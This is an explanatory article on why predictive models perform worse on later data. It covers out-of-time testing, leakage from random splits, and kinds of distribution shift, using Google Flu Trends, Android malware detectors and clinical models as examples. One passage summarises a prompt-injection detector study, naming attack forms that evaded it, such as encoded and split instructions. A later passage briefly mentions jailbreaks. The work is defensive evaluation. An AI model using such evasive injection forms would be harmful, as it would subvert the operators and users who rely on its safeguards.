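# Why Predictive Models Perform Worse on Later Data, and How to Report It

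## What it means to test a model on a later period

A predictive model is a rule that researchers fit to past cases and then apply to new ones, for example to estimate how many people have flu this week or whether a file is malicious. Researchers test the rule on cases they did not use to fit it, usually from the same period as the rest of the data. An out-of-time test instead uses only cases from after the training data ends, and models often do worse on it. Google Flu Trends, a service that Google ran from 2008 to 2015, is a well-known example of a model whose early accuracy did not last.

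### Google Flu Trends

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects weekly reports on the share of doctor visits that are for influenza-like illness, meaning fever with a cough or sore throat. Its figures come out one to two weeks late. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, tried to produce the same number within about a day from Google searches. They took the 50 million most common US queries and checked how closely the weekly volume of each one followed the CDC figures in nine regions. The 45 best queries went into the model. Its single input, $Q$, is the share of a region's searches that match those queries, and its output, $P$, is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness:

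$$\text{logit}(P) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(Q) + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The team fitted this line to 128 weeks between September 2003 and March 2007, and the estimates had an average correlation of 0.90 with the CDC figures. They then tested it on 42 later weeks, up to May 2008, which they had kept out of every earlier step. Flu Trends passed this out-of-time test with a correlation of 0.97.

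The H1N1 flu pandemic began in spring 2009. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a joint evaluation by Google and CDC staff, reports that the model's correlation with the official figures fell from 0.91 in the years before the pandemic to 0.29 in its first wave. Queries about complications such as pneumonia made up 42% of the search volume in the model, and during the pandemic people made fewer of these searches than expected for the amount of illness. The training data also contained only seasonal flu, whereas this virus arrived in spring. Google rebuilt the model in September 2009 with about 160 queries and data from the pandemic's first months.

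The second model looked good for three years. According to Google's own account, by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, in *Google Disease Trends*, the largest national error from the 2008 launch until the 2012–13 season was 1.13 percentage points. Then, for the week of 13 January 2013, the CDC figure was 4.52% and the Flu Trends estimate was 10.56%. (Short retellings tend to merge the two models. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, for instance, write that the "same model" worked in 2008 and failed in 2013.)

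Google's engineers blamed news coverage, which they thought had led worried but healthy people to search for flu information. They had built their filter for sudden spikes to handle surges of a few days, but this one lasted all season. They had also stopped refitting the model every year because it was doing well. When they retrained it on data from 2003 to 2012, the estimate for that January week fell to 8.21%. By that measure, the out-of-date fit explains about two fifths of the error, and the same type of model would still have been badly wrong with newer data. A different regression method, the elastic net, lowered the estimate to 5.82%, but the engineers tried it only after they knew how the season had gone.

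News coverage of one winter is unlikely to explain all of the error. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, note that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, and found that the first two versions of the model became less accurate the longer each was in use. *Some models are useful, but for how long?* (2024) likewise attributes much of the error in the 2011–12 season to a decline in accuracy over time.

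A model's estimates can track later data closely and still be far too high or too low. In *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) compared the estimates with national surveillance using R², the share of the variation in one series that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. R² fell from 0.91 in the fitting period to 0.64 in later use for the first model, and from 0.94 to 0.73 for the second. Yet within the 2012–13 season alone it was 0.90, because the estimates rose and fell at roughly the right times, even though they put the season's excess illness at 2.7 times the level in the surveillance data. Katsikopoulos and colleagues give a small example: predictions of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15, though each is 10 too low. The 0.97 from the 2008 test was also a correlation,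 so it gave no assurance about the level of the estimates.

Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, think the service's reputation is worse than it deserves. Across US regions, its mean squared error was 5.85 in 2012–13 and 0.36 over the five other seasons they studied, which corresponds to typical misses of about 2.4 and 0.6 percentage points. They showed that a correction based on the previous three weeks of CDC figures and search estimates would have removed 80% of the 2012–13 error. Katsikopoulos and colleagues judge the service less favorably. Between 2007 and 2015, repeating the previous week's CDC figure gave an average error of 0.20 points, against 0.38 for Flu Trends. In both comparisons the improvement came from recent official data, which the Flu Trends model did not use from week to week.

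Testing flu models on later data is now routine. CDC evaluates flu forecasts at the end of every season, according to its *Flu forecasting* page. In September 2026, Google reported that its newer AI model had ranked first for predicting flu hospital admissions (Shamsi, 2026, *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations*). However, one season's ranking is weak evidence about the next. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* reports that over ten years of FluSight contests, performance varied by season and no single type of model was consistently best.

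### Training, validation and test data

Developers usually divide their data into three parts. They use the training data to set the model's coefficients, the validation data to make choices such as how many inputs to include, and the test data for one final measurement. Ginsberg and colleagues chose their 45 queries by cross-validation, which uses the same data for training and validation in turn. They fitted models on 96 of the 128 weeks, scored them on the other 32, and did this four times, leaving out different weeks each time. The 42 later weeks were their test data.

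Many developers use a random split, dividing the data into training and test sets by chance and ignoring dates. They justify this by assuming that all cases, past and future, are independent draws from one distribution. If that holds, the test cases represent next year's cases as well as any others would.

To state what happens when it fails, it helps to give the distribution a date. Following Yao and colleagues, let $P_t(x, y)$ be the distribution of cases at time $t$, where $x$ stands for the inputs and $y$ for the outcome. Training data that ends at a cut-off $T$ is then a mixture,

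$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_{t \le T} \lambda_t P_t ,$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the share of the data that comes from time $t$. Write $L_t(f)$ for the average error of a model $f$ on cases from $P_t$. A test on held-out cases from the training period, called an in-period test, estimates the mixture $\sum_{t \le T} \lambda_t L_t(f)$. An out-of-time test on cases from a time $h$ after the cut-off estimates $L_{T+h}(f)$. The interval $h$ is the horizon.

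If $P_t$ never changes, the two quantities are equal whatever the date of the test cases. Any change in $P_t$ is a temporal shift. It can affect the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them. By January 2013 the relation had clearly changed, because the same volume of flu searches went with much less flu than before. $P_t$ may also stay the same from one period to the next, so an out-of-time test may show no fall in performance. Random splits have another weakness, leakage, in which the training data contains information that the model would not have had in use.

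### The basic measures on one table

Flu Trends estimated a quantity, but many other models sort cases into two classes, and their performance measures are calculated from counts. Suppose a company trains a malware detector on files from one year. It runs an in-period test on 10,000 held-out files from that year and an out-of-time test on 10,000 files from the following year. Each test set contains 100 malicious files. The model gives each file a score, which here is its estimated probability that the file is malicious. In this example, only three scores are possible.

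| Score | In-period: malicious | In-period: harmless | Out-of-time: malicious | Out-of-time: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 120 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 270 | 40 | 360 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 9,570 | 30 | 9,420 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 100 | 9,900 |

The company picks a threshold and flags every file that scores above it. A threshold of 0.3 flags only the files in the top row, and 0.05 flags the top two rows. The usual measures can then be calculated directly.

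| Measure | Calculation | In-period | Out-of-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | malicious files ÷ all files | 1% | 1% |
| Sensitivity, threshold 0.3 | flagged malicious ÷ all malicious | 60% | 30% |
| False-positive rate, threshold 0.3 | flagged harmless ÷ all harmless | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Precision, threshold 0.3 | flagged malicious ÷ all flagged | 50% | 20% |
| Sensitivity, threshold 0.05 | as above | 90% | 70% |
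| False-positive rate, threshold 0.05 | as above | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Precision, threshold 0.05 | as above | 21% | 13% |
| AUC | area under the ROC curve | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Sensitivity also goes by the names recall and true-positive rate. Lowering the threshold raises it, but at the price of more false alarms.

Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the model. If $s$ is the sensitivity, $r$ the false-positive rate and $\pi$ the base rate, then

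$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + r(1-\pi)} .$$

Suppose only 50 of the 10,000 in-period files were malicious and the model distinguished malicious from harmless files just as well. At a threshold of 0.3, the company would flag 30 malicious files and about 60 harmless ones, and precision would drop from 50% to 33%. Precision can therefore fall between two periods without the model getting worse. In the table, the base rate is 1% in both periods, so the drop comes entirely from the scores.

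Accuracy, the share of all files classified correctly, is nearly useless at a base rate this low, because flagging no files would give 99.0% accuracy. At a threshold of 0.3, accuracy falls only from 99.0% in-period to 98.1% out-of-time, although the company now catches half as many malicious files.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It starts at (0, 0), where no file scores above the threshold, and ends at (1, 1), where every file does. For the in-period test it passes through (0.006, 0.60) and (0.033, 0.90), and for the out-of-time test through (0.012, 0.30) and (0.048, 0.70). The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

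None of these measures depends on calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about half of the files it scores at 0.5 are malicious. In-period, 60 of the 120 files with that score were malicious, as predicted. A year later, 30 of 150 were, or 20%. The middle score was still accurate, with 40 malicious files out of 400, but 30 of the files with the lowest score were malicious, when the predicted probabilities imply about 9.

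### Which question each test suits

A model can have 60% sensitivity on an in-period test and 30% on an out-of-time test, and both figures can be correct. An in-period test measures how well the model handles new cases from the period it was trained on. That is the right figure for a company that wants to label the rest of an archive from the training year, and it is a good check that the model has not merely memorised its training files. A company that plans to use the model for a year without updating it needs the out-of-time figure. Researchers can run both tests on one dataset. For most of their tasks, Yao and colleagues hold out 10% of the cases from each training period for the in-period test and use all the later periods for the out-of-time test.

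An out-of-time result holds for the forecast horizon and period conditions that were tested. The 42-week Flu Trends test included one ordinary flu season and ended in May 2008, ten months before the 2009 pandemic began.

The fall from 60% to 30% also has two possible causes. The model may be out of date, or the later files may be harder for any model to classify. The company could tell which is responsible by training a new model on files from the second year and testing it on held-out files from the same year. If the new model caught 60%, the old one would be out of date. If it also caught only 30%, regular retraining would not restore the lost sensitivity.

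## How a random split lets the future into training

A random split puts cases from every month in both the training and test sets, so the model trains on some cases that are newer than some of the cases it is tested on. A model in use can learn only from older cases. The more the newer cases help the model predict the older ones, the more the random split raises its test score. Research on Android malware first demonstrated this effect.

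### One set of apps, four ways to split it

Security researchers had already advised training malware detectors only on apps older than the test apps. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018, presented at USENIX Security 2019) measured what happens when researchers ignore that advice. The study used 129,728 Android apps dated from January 2014 to December 2016. It counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus programs flagged it and as harmless if none did, and it excluded apps flagged by one to three. About 10% of the apps were malware, in line with estimates for Android apps in general.

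They tested two published detectors. DREBIN is a linear classifier, which adds up weights for features such as the permissions an app requests. MaMaDroid uses the order in which an app's code calls Android functions as input to a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees.

The score they reported is F1, the harmonic mean of precision $p$ and sensitivity $s$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ps}{p+s} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

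Here $TP$ is the number of malicious apps that the detector flags, $FP$ the number of harmless apps it flags, and $FN$ the number of malicious apps it misses. F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and low if either precision or sensitivity is low. For the company's malware detector in the earlier example, F1 at a threshold of 0.3 is 0.55 in-period and 0.24 out-of-time.

| How the researchers split the apps (10% malware) | DREBIN F1 | MaMaDroid F1 |
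|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation, all three years mixed | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Ten-fold cross-validation assigns the apps at random to ten parts and holds out each part in turn. Only the bottom row matches what a company could do in practice. A neural network that uses DREBIN's inputs scored about the same as DREBIN under ten-fold cross-validation. Over the 24 months of the out-of-time test, the network averaged 0.64 and DREBIN 0.58, although DREBIN did better in the first few months. The random split therefore also did not show which detector would last longer.

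Leakage explains only part of the fall from 0.91 to 0.58. Malware changed after 2014, and a detector trained on 2014 apps would have met the new kinds in use. The out-of-time setting also trains on one year of apps, while cross-validation trains on nine tenths of three years. The experiment does not separate these causes. Splitting the apps from a single year, with related malware kept together in either training or testing, could isolate part of the leakage because little time would pass between the two.

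F1 also depends on the base rate. A detector that flags every app scores 0.18 when 10% of the apps are malware and 0.95 when 90% are. MaMaDroid's developers reported an F1 of up to 0.99 on data that was 86% malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware for both training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 0.97 under cross-validation and 0.96 on later apps. Anyone who saw only those two scores would conclude that the detector did not decay.

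In *TESSERACT*, an extended version of the study, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) found the same problems using 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They also tested detectors for malicious Windows programs and PDF files, where change over time was less pronounced, so the Android figures are a poor guide to the size of the gap elsewhere.

### Near-identical neighbours in time

Leakage through time is simplest to see in sensor data. In *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026) used records taken once a second on a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker between August 2024 and June 2025. They kept 3.9 million records of steady cruising and trained models to estimate fuel flow from speed, wind, waves and how deep the ship sat in the water.

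A cruising ship's records change very little from one second to the next. Suppose a random split puts 20% of them in the test set and the rest in training. Each test record has one neighbour a second earlier and one a second later, and the chance that both are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The other 96% of test records have a near copy in the training data.

The team measured performance with a version of R² that compares two errors on the test set:

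$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{constant}}}$$

Here $E_{\text{model}}$ is the model's mean squared error, and $E_{\text{constant}}$ is the mean squared error of always guessing the average fuel flow in the test set. Unlike the straight-line R² used for Flu Trends, this R² penalises estimates that are consistently too high or too low. It is negative when the model does worse than the constant guess.

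| Model | R², random 80:20 split | R², last 20% of records as test set |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.99 | −0.36 |
| XGBoost | 0.98 | −0.10 |
| Ridge regression | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Random forests and XGBoost both combine many decision trees, which can store fine detail about individual stretches of the voyage. That detail helps a lot when a test record lies one second from a training record. Ridge regression is a linear formula that keeps its coefficients small, so it has much less room to memorise. Its score rose on the later records, so an out-of-time test does not always give a lower score. The rise also suggests that the later records were not harder to predict in general, and that the tree models failed because of what they had learned.

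Researchers often repeat a random split with different random seeds to check that the result is stable. Chittamuru and colleagues did this ten times, and each model's typical error varied by less than 0.1 litres an hour. The check could not reveal the problem, because every new split puts near copies in both the training and test sets.

They argue that the effect grows with the sampling rate and matters little for the daily reports that older fuel models relied on. Many studies still use random splits with high-frequency data. One study they review trained a model on 4.4 days of one-second records from an oil tanker and reached an R² of 0.998 on random splits. That figure may largely measure how well the model fills in the seconds between its training records.

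### Families of related cases

Cases can be closely related even if they are far apart in time. Malware writers, for example, often release many variants of one program, together called a family. A detector trained on one variant can often recognise the others. According to Pendlebury and colleagues, ten-fold cross-validation is likely to put at least one member of every family into the training data. But after the cut-off, new families appear that the detector has no examples of.

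*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) reports a similar comparison for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that a language model reads. The dataset has 5,441 artificial prompts built from shared templates. A fine-tuned classifier scored 100% on a random split, where about 70% of the test prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt.

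Akhi then withheld three types of attack from training: encoded text, instructions cut into pieces, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy on a test set that included them was 75.5%. Labelling every prompt in that set as malicious would have scored 66.0%. In a repeat of the experiment, every attack the classifier missed belonged to a withheld type.

This split is by attack type, not date. It measures how well the classifier handles unfamiliar kinds of attack, but not how far its accuracy would fall after six months, which depends on how quickly attackers adopt new methods.

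In a further test, Akhi added just 24 examples of encoded and cut-up attacks to the training data, and the classifier's accuracy on the remaining prompts rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. But on a separate set of harmless encoded prompts, the share it labelled correctly fell from 92% to 9%, apparently because it had learned to treat any encoded text as an attack. This shortcut would raise the score on a random split whenever the split's harmless prompts contained no encoded text.

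### The same person or device on both sides

Several cases can also come from one person, as when a hospital takes many images of each patient. If a random split puts some of a patient's images in the training set and others in the test set, the model can recognise features of the patient and reuse what it learned about them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite a study that was meant to show that a method for predicting gene mutations from tissue images works for new patients, but had the same patients in its training and test sets.

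Whether such overlap is leakage depends on the intended use. Kapoor and Narayanan count dependence between training and test cases as leakage unless the scientific claim is about cases with the same dependence. For example, testing a model on new images of patients in the training data is fair if a clinic will use the model to monitor returning patients, but not if it will use the model to screen new ones.

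Splitting by date does not remove the overlap in users between training and test data. In *From Leakage to Fidelity*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2027) examined models that predict how far a post, a scientific paper or a product promotion will spread. Researchers usually assign these items to training or testing at random. Peng and colleagues compared this with a split into consecutive time windows. The overlap fell from 80% to 63% for promotions on the shopping site Taobao, but rose in the other three datasets. They had to separate the users explicitly to bring it to zero.

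Changing the split still mattered a great deal for one dataset, on citations of physics papers. The seven methods' prediction errors were 38% to 151% higher with time windows than with the random split. CasFlow fell from first place to fifth, and the team's own method, CasTemp, rose from second to first. On the other three datasets, CasTemp came first under both splits.

Shared users cannot explain the result for citations, since their share was only 7% under the random split and 18% with time windows. Another possible cause is that training cascades from the same years reveal general bursts of activity. Some of the extra error may also come from a slight difference in the tasks, because cascades are all followed from their first day under the random split, whereas the time windows include some that started long before.

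### Inputs that contain later information

A date split also fails when an input contains information from after the moment of prediction. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines models that predict whether a patient will die during a hospital stay. Many such models use the diagnosis codes in the patient's record, but hospitals finalise those codes for billing after the patient has left or died.

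The researchers trained three models on the codes alone, using 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital. They tested on admissions with later dates and removed any patient who also appeared in the training data. The public database shifts its dates to protect privacy, so the order may be only approximate. The models had AUCs between 0.97 and 0.98. The codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among the strongest predictors, but in most cases doctors could not have known them at admission. Of 92 published models that predicted an outcome within the same stay, 37 used these codes, even though the database's documentation warns against it.

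Splitting by date could not help here because the test records had the same fault as the training records. Researchers have to check when each input's value became known. Chittamuru and colleagues similarly left out engine speed and thrust because both reflect how hard the engines are already working, and a planner estimating fuel before the voyage does not have those values.

Leakage can also enter while researchers prepare the data. If they fill in missing values with statistics from the whole dataset, information from the test cases gets into the training cases. Kapoor and Narayanan checked 12 papers on predicting civil wars that had public code and data, and found leakage in four. Those four were the only ones that reported a large advantage for complex models over logistic regression, a much older method. One had filled in missing values for training and test data together, two had misused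 a dataset with filled-in values, and one had used inputs that were proxies for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their advantage in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

### Positives and negatives from different periods

If the positive cases mostly come from one period and the negative cases from another, a model can score well by learning the date. This happened in the Android experiment when Pendlebury and colleagues took malware and harmless apps from different periods. DREBIN scored 0.77, compared with 0.58 in the realistic test, even though the test malware was newer than the training malware. Android adds new programming functions over time, so an app that uses a recent one cannot be old. If all the harmless apps are recent, a model can use these functions to separate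 the classes without learning anything about malicious behaviour.

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a text was in a language model's training data. Developers rarely publish that data, so researchers have to guess which texts were in it. One popular benchmark, WikiMIA, treats Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as members and pages from after 2023 as non-members.

In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tried to solve the benchmark without using any language model. All figures below are sensitivities at a 5% false-positive rate.

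| Method | Sensitivity on WikiMIA |
|---|---|
| Best published attack, with access to the language model | 43.2% |
| Checking whether the latest date in the text is before 2023 | 52.3% |
| Classifier that looks only at which words occur | 94.7% |

The word classifier was trained on a random 80% of the texts and tested on the rest, so its training data included texts from both periods. A high score on this benchmark is therefore not evidence that an attack detects membership. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports a related pattern, in which attacks generally looked more successful the later the non-member texts were.

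A shorter gap between the periods weakens the clue but may not remove it. In another benchmark, the members were scientific papers from February 2023 and the non-members were from March. Das and colleagues used words that were more common in the February papers to identify members, and reached a sensitivity of 2.7% at a false-positive rate of 1%. At the same false-positive rate, the best published attack reached 2.5% and random guessing gives 1%.

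### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan gathered reviews from 17 scientific fields and counted 294 papers with some form of leakage. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These papers are not a representative sample, so the count can't be used to estimate what share of all papers is affected. It also includes errors unrelated to time, such as having no test set. Of the 41 reviews on the list, four report temporal leakage and eleven report dependence between training and test cases.

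### When a random split is the right test

A random split suits questions about the training period itself, such as those about the archive of files in the earlier example. It also suits an engineer who wants to fill in isolated missing seconds in the icebreaker's fuel log, because the log has records from just before and just after each gap. For that job, the relevant figure is the random forest's R² of 0.99, not −0.36.

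A random split also suits membership inference, because a fair test needs members and non-members that do not differ in date. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test from language models whose developers published the training data and its order. Developers shuffle the texts before training, so chance decides which ones a model has seen at any given point. The benchmark takes a copy of each model saved partway through training and uses the texts seen by then as members and the later ones as non-members. Classifiers given only the text now did no better than guessing. Neither did six published attacks, which had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.52 on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues note that a much more compute-intensive attack, which requires training many additional models, has succeeded elsewhere.

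A random split can be unsound even when the question concerns a single period. Positives and negatives must still come from the same dates, and the test set needs a realistic base rate. If the model will be used on new patients or new malware families within that period, researchers should also keep all the data from each patient or family on one side of the split.

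## What changes in the data over time

Leakage aside, a model does worse on later data when the distribution of cases, $P_t(x, y)$, changes in a way that hurts it. Researchers classify these changes by splitting the distribution into two factors, which they can do in either order:

$$P_t(x, y) = P_t(x)\,P_t(y \mid x) = P_t(y)\,P_t(x \mid y)$$

$P_t(x)$ describes how common each input is, and $P_t(y \mid x)$ gives the probability of each outcome for a given input. With two classes, $P_t(y)$ is the base rate, and $P_t(x \mid y)$ describes what positive and negative cases look like.

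### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Covariate shift is a change in $P_t(x)$ while $P_t(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Label shift is a change in the base rate while $P_t(x \mid y)$ stays the same. Concept drift is a change in $P_t(y \mid x)$.

The categories overlap. When malware becomes more common, a file with suspicious features becomes more likely to be malicious, so label shift also changes $P_t(y \mid x)$. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) instead defines concept drift as a change in $P_t(x \mid y)$. This definition separates concept drift from label shift but makes it overlap with covariate shift.

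The table shows how each change affects a model that nobody updates. A frozen threshold is one the developer sets on earlier data and never adjusts.

| | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC curve | Can rise or fall | Stays the same | Often falls, but can stay almost the same |
| Results at a frozen threshold | Sensitivity and false-positive rate can both change | Both stay the same, but precision changes | Sensitivity and false-positive rate can both change |
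| Predicted probabilities | Stay right if they were right for every input | Become too high or too low | Become wrong for the affected inputs |

Covariate shift can greatly reduce a model's sensitivity at a fixed threshold even if its predicted probabilities stay correct. In the earlier malware example, 300 of 10,000 files scored 0.1. Suppose that the next year 1,200 of 10,000 files score 0.1 and fewer score 0.001, but a file with a given score is as likely to be malicious as before. There are now 189 malicious files, and 120 of them score 0.1. With the threshold still at 0.3, the company misses those 120 and catches only 60 of the 189, so its sensitivity falls from 60% to 32%. The false-positive rate stays at 0.6%, and the AUC falls only from 0.94 to 0.93.

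The condition in the table's last row matters because a model can overstate the risk for one group of cases and understate it for another. These errors can cancel out in-period and then show up when the mix of groups changes. Even a perfect model's performance can change under covariate shift, because the new mix may be easier or harder to classify. In a simulation in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024), the scores of predictors taken directly from the new distribution still changed as the shift grew.

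Label shift doesn't change the ROC curve, because each axis of the curve uses only one class, but it does make the predicted probabilities wrong. In the earlier example with half as many malicious files, only a third of the files that scored 0.5 were malicious. A developer who knows the new base rate can correct the probabilities by multiplying each file's predicted odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old.

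Concept drift has the least predictable effects. If a new treatment halves every patient's risk, the model still ranks patients well but predicts about twice the true risk. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports that the EuroSCORE, a 1999 formula for heart surgery risk, became outdated because patients' outcomes improved quickly. In Flu Trends, by contrast, the meaning of the inputs changed.

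The change to expect depends partly on whether the inputs are causes or effects of the outcome. A model that predicts heart attacks from age and smoking uses causes, and $P_t(x)$ changes if its hospital starts to see older patients. A model that diagnoses an infection from its symptoms uses effects, and an outbreak changes $P_t(y)$. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) concludes that in the first situation calibration should hold while the model's ability to separate the classes changes, and that in the second this ability should hold while calibration changes.

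Real data often mixes all three kinds of shift. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010, with an unchanged threshold of 10% risk. Of every 100 patients admitted between 2017 and 2019, 11 had sepsis. The model missed one more of them than it would have at its 2008–2010 error rates, and it raised seven more false alarms among the other 89. Both error rates rose, so label shift alone can't explain the change.

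### New kinds of case

A model can lose sensitivity simply because a kind of case that it handles badly becomes more common. Suppose a detector catches 98% of attacks of kinds that were in its training data and 75% of attacks of new kinds. If new kinds make up a share $w$ of all attacks, its overall sensitivity is

$$s = (1 - w) \times 98\% + w \times 75\%$$

| Share of attacks that are new kinds | Overall sensitivity | Attacks missed per 1,000 |
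|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% | 22 |
| 18% | 93.9% | 61 |

The detector performs the same on each group as before, yet it misses nearly three times as many attacks. At the 18% share, about 45 of the 61 misses are new kinds of attack. Overall sensitivity at the 1% share is also almost useless for judging how the detector handles new attacks, because it would still be 97.0% if the detector caught none of them.

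The same thing can happen to the false-positive rate. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* gives an example with classes A, B and C, in which the classifier labels a quarter of C cases as A but never labels B cases as A. A stays at half of all cases, while C grows from a quarter to three eighths and B shrinks from a quarter to an eighth. The false-positive rate for A then rises from 12.5% to 18.8%. Someone who compared only A with everything else would see a constant base rate and might wrongly conclude that the classifier had deteriorated.

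COVID-19 was a new kind of case for every hospital model. The University of Michigan paused the alerts from its sepsis model in April 2020, within four weeks of its first COVID-19 admission, after nurses reported too many alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the new case mix could have made the model less accurate. It also points out that over a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave went to intensive care or died, which means many of the extra alerts may have been correct.

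### Attackers who adapt

Malware writers have a reason to change whatever a detector catches. The kinds it misses are the ones that make money, so the detector itself is likely to increase their share $w$. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to break its safety rules, present the same problem.

If attackers change and harmless users do not, only the positive part of $P_t(x \mid y)$ changes. The false-positive rate at a frozen threshold stays the same while sensitivity falls, so the ROC curve drops straight down at that point. In the earlier malware example, the share of harmless files that the company flagged doubled from 0.6% to 1.2%. New malware could not have caused that, so the harmless files must have changed as well.

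### Changes in records and software

Data can change because people record it differently, even when the world stays much the same. The public version of MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, hides the year of treatment, so researchers had usually split the data without regard to date. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019) obtained the years and tested models on later patients. After a system-wide change in record-keeping in 2008, a random forest's AUC fell by 0.29 for predicting death and by 0.10 for predicting length of stay. Combining the raw record entries into broader features made the models more robust.

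Smaller changes of this kind may be common. Kopanitsa (2026, *Validation is not enough*) followed four AI systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment, with no changes to the models or thresholds. The decline in calibration was much more strongly associated with missing inputs than with patient demographics. The standardised coefficients, which put different indicators on one scale, ranged from −0.21 to −0.42 for missing inputs and from −0.03 to −0.06 for demographics. In the two acute-care systems, the inputs most often missing were those that have to arrive quickly, such as recent vital signs and pending laboratory results. These are associations in four systems, so they do not prove that the missing data caused the decline.

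The right remedy depends on the cause. If blood-pressure readings disappear because a software connection has failed, engineers should repair the connection rather than retrain the model to work around the fault. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reproduces both a population change and a data fault on older cases with known outcomes, to estimate how well the model is doing now and how much a repair would help. In tests with simulated faults, treating the population change and the fault separately generally improved both estimates.

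### Models that change the outcomes

When people act on a model's predictions, they can change the outcomes it predicts. Jenkins and colleagues cite a warning by Lenert and colleagues that models in clinical use can alter the data and therefore their own performance, and that they can become hazardous if nobody monitors them.

Suppose a model divides 2,000 patients into two equal groups with heart-attack risks of 30% and 10%. Its AUC is 0.66. Doctors then treat the high-risk group, whose risk falls to 15%. The treatment prevents 150 heart attacks but also lowers the AUC to 0.56. The lower AUC makes the model look worse, even though it helped doctors choose which patients to treat.

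The opposite can also happen. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that used to give radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer. The centre now reserves it for those with the longest predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it would have helped. They die sooner, the survival gap between the two groups widens, and the model's AUC goes up.

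The researchers worked out when each result occurs for a model with one yes-or-no input, used in a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. In that setting, whether a higher AUC is a good sign depends on the old policy and on whether doctors now treat the high-risk or the low-risk patients. The researchers also show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed outcomes and so does not help with treatment decisions.

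Retraining a model can make its performance worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a patient with severe lung failure whose predicted survival is 9%. Because this is below 10%, doctors withhold a form of life support, and the patient dies. The death then enters the next model's training data as evidence that such patients do not survive. HealthDay (2023) reports that in a simulation with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions, a mortality model lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity, the share of negative cases it correctly leaves unflagged, after retraining. University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* concludes that hospitals need to track which patients a model's predictions affected.

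### Attributing a drop by reweighting cases

A model's performance can fall because the inputs change or because the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) estimates how much each contributes by comparing the earlier and later data on the inputs they have in common.

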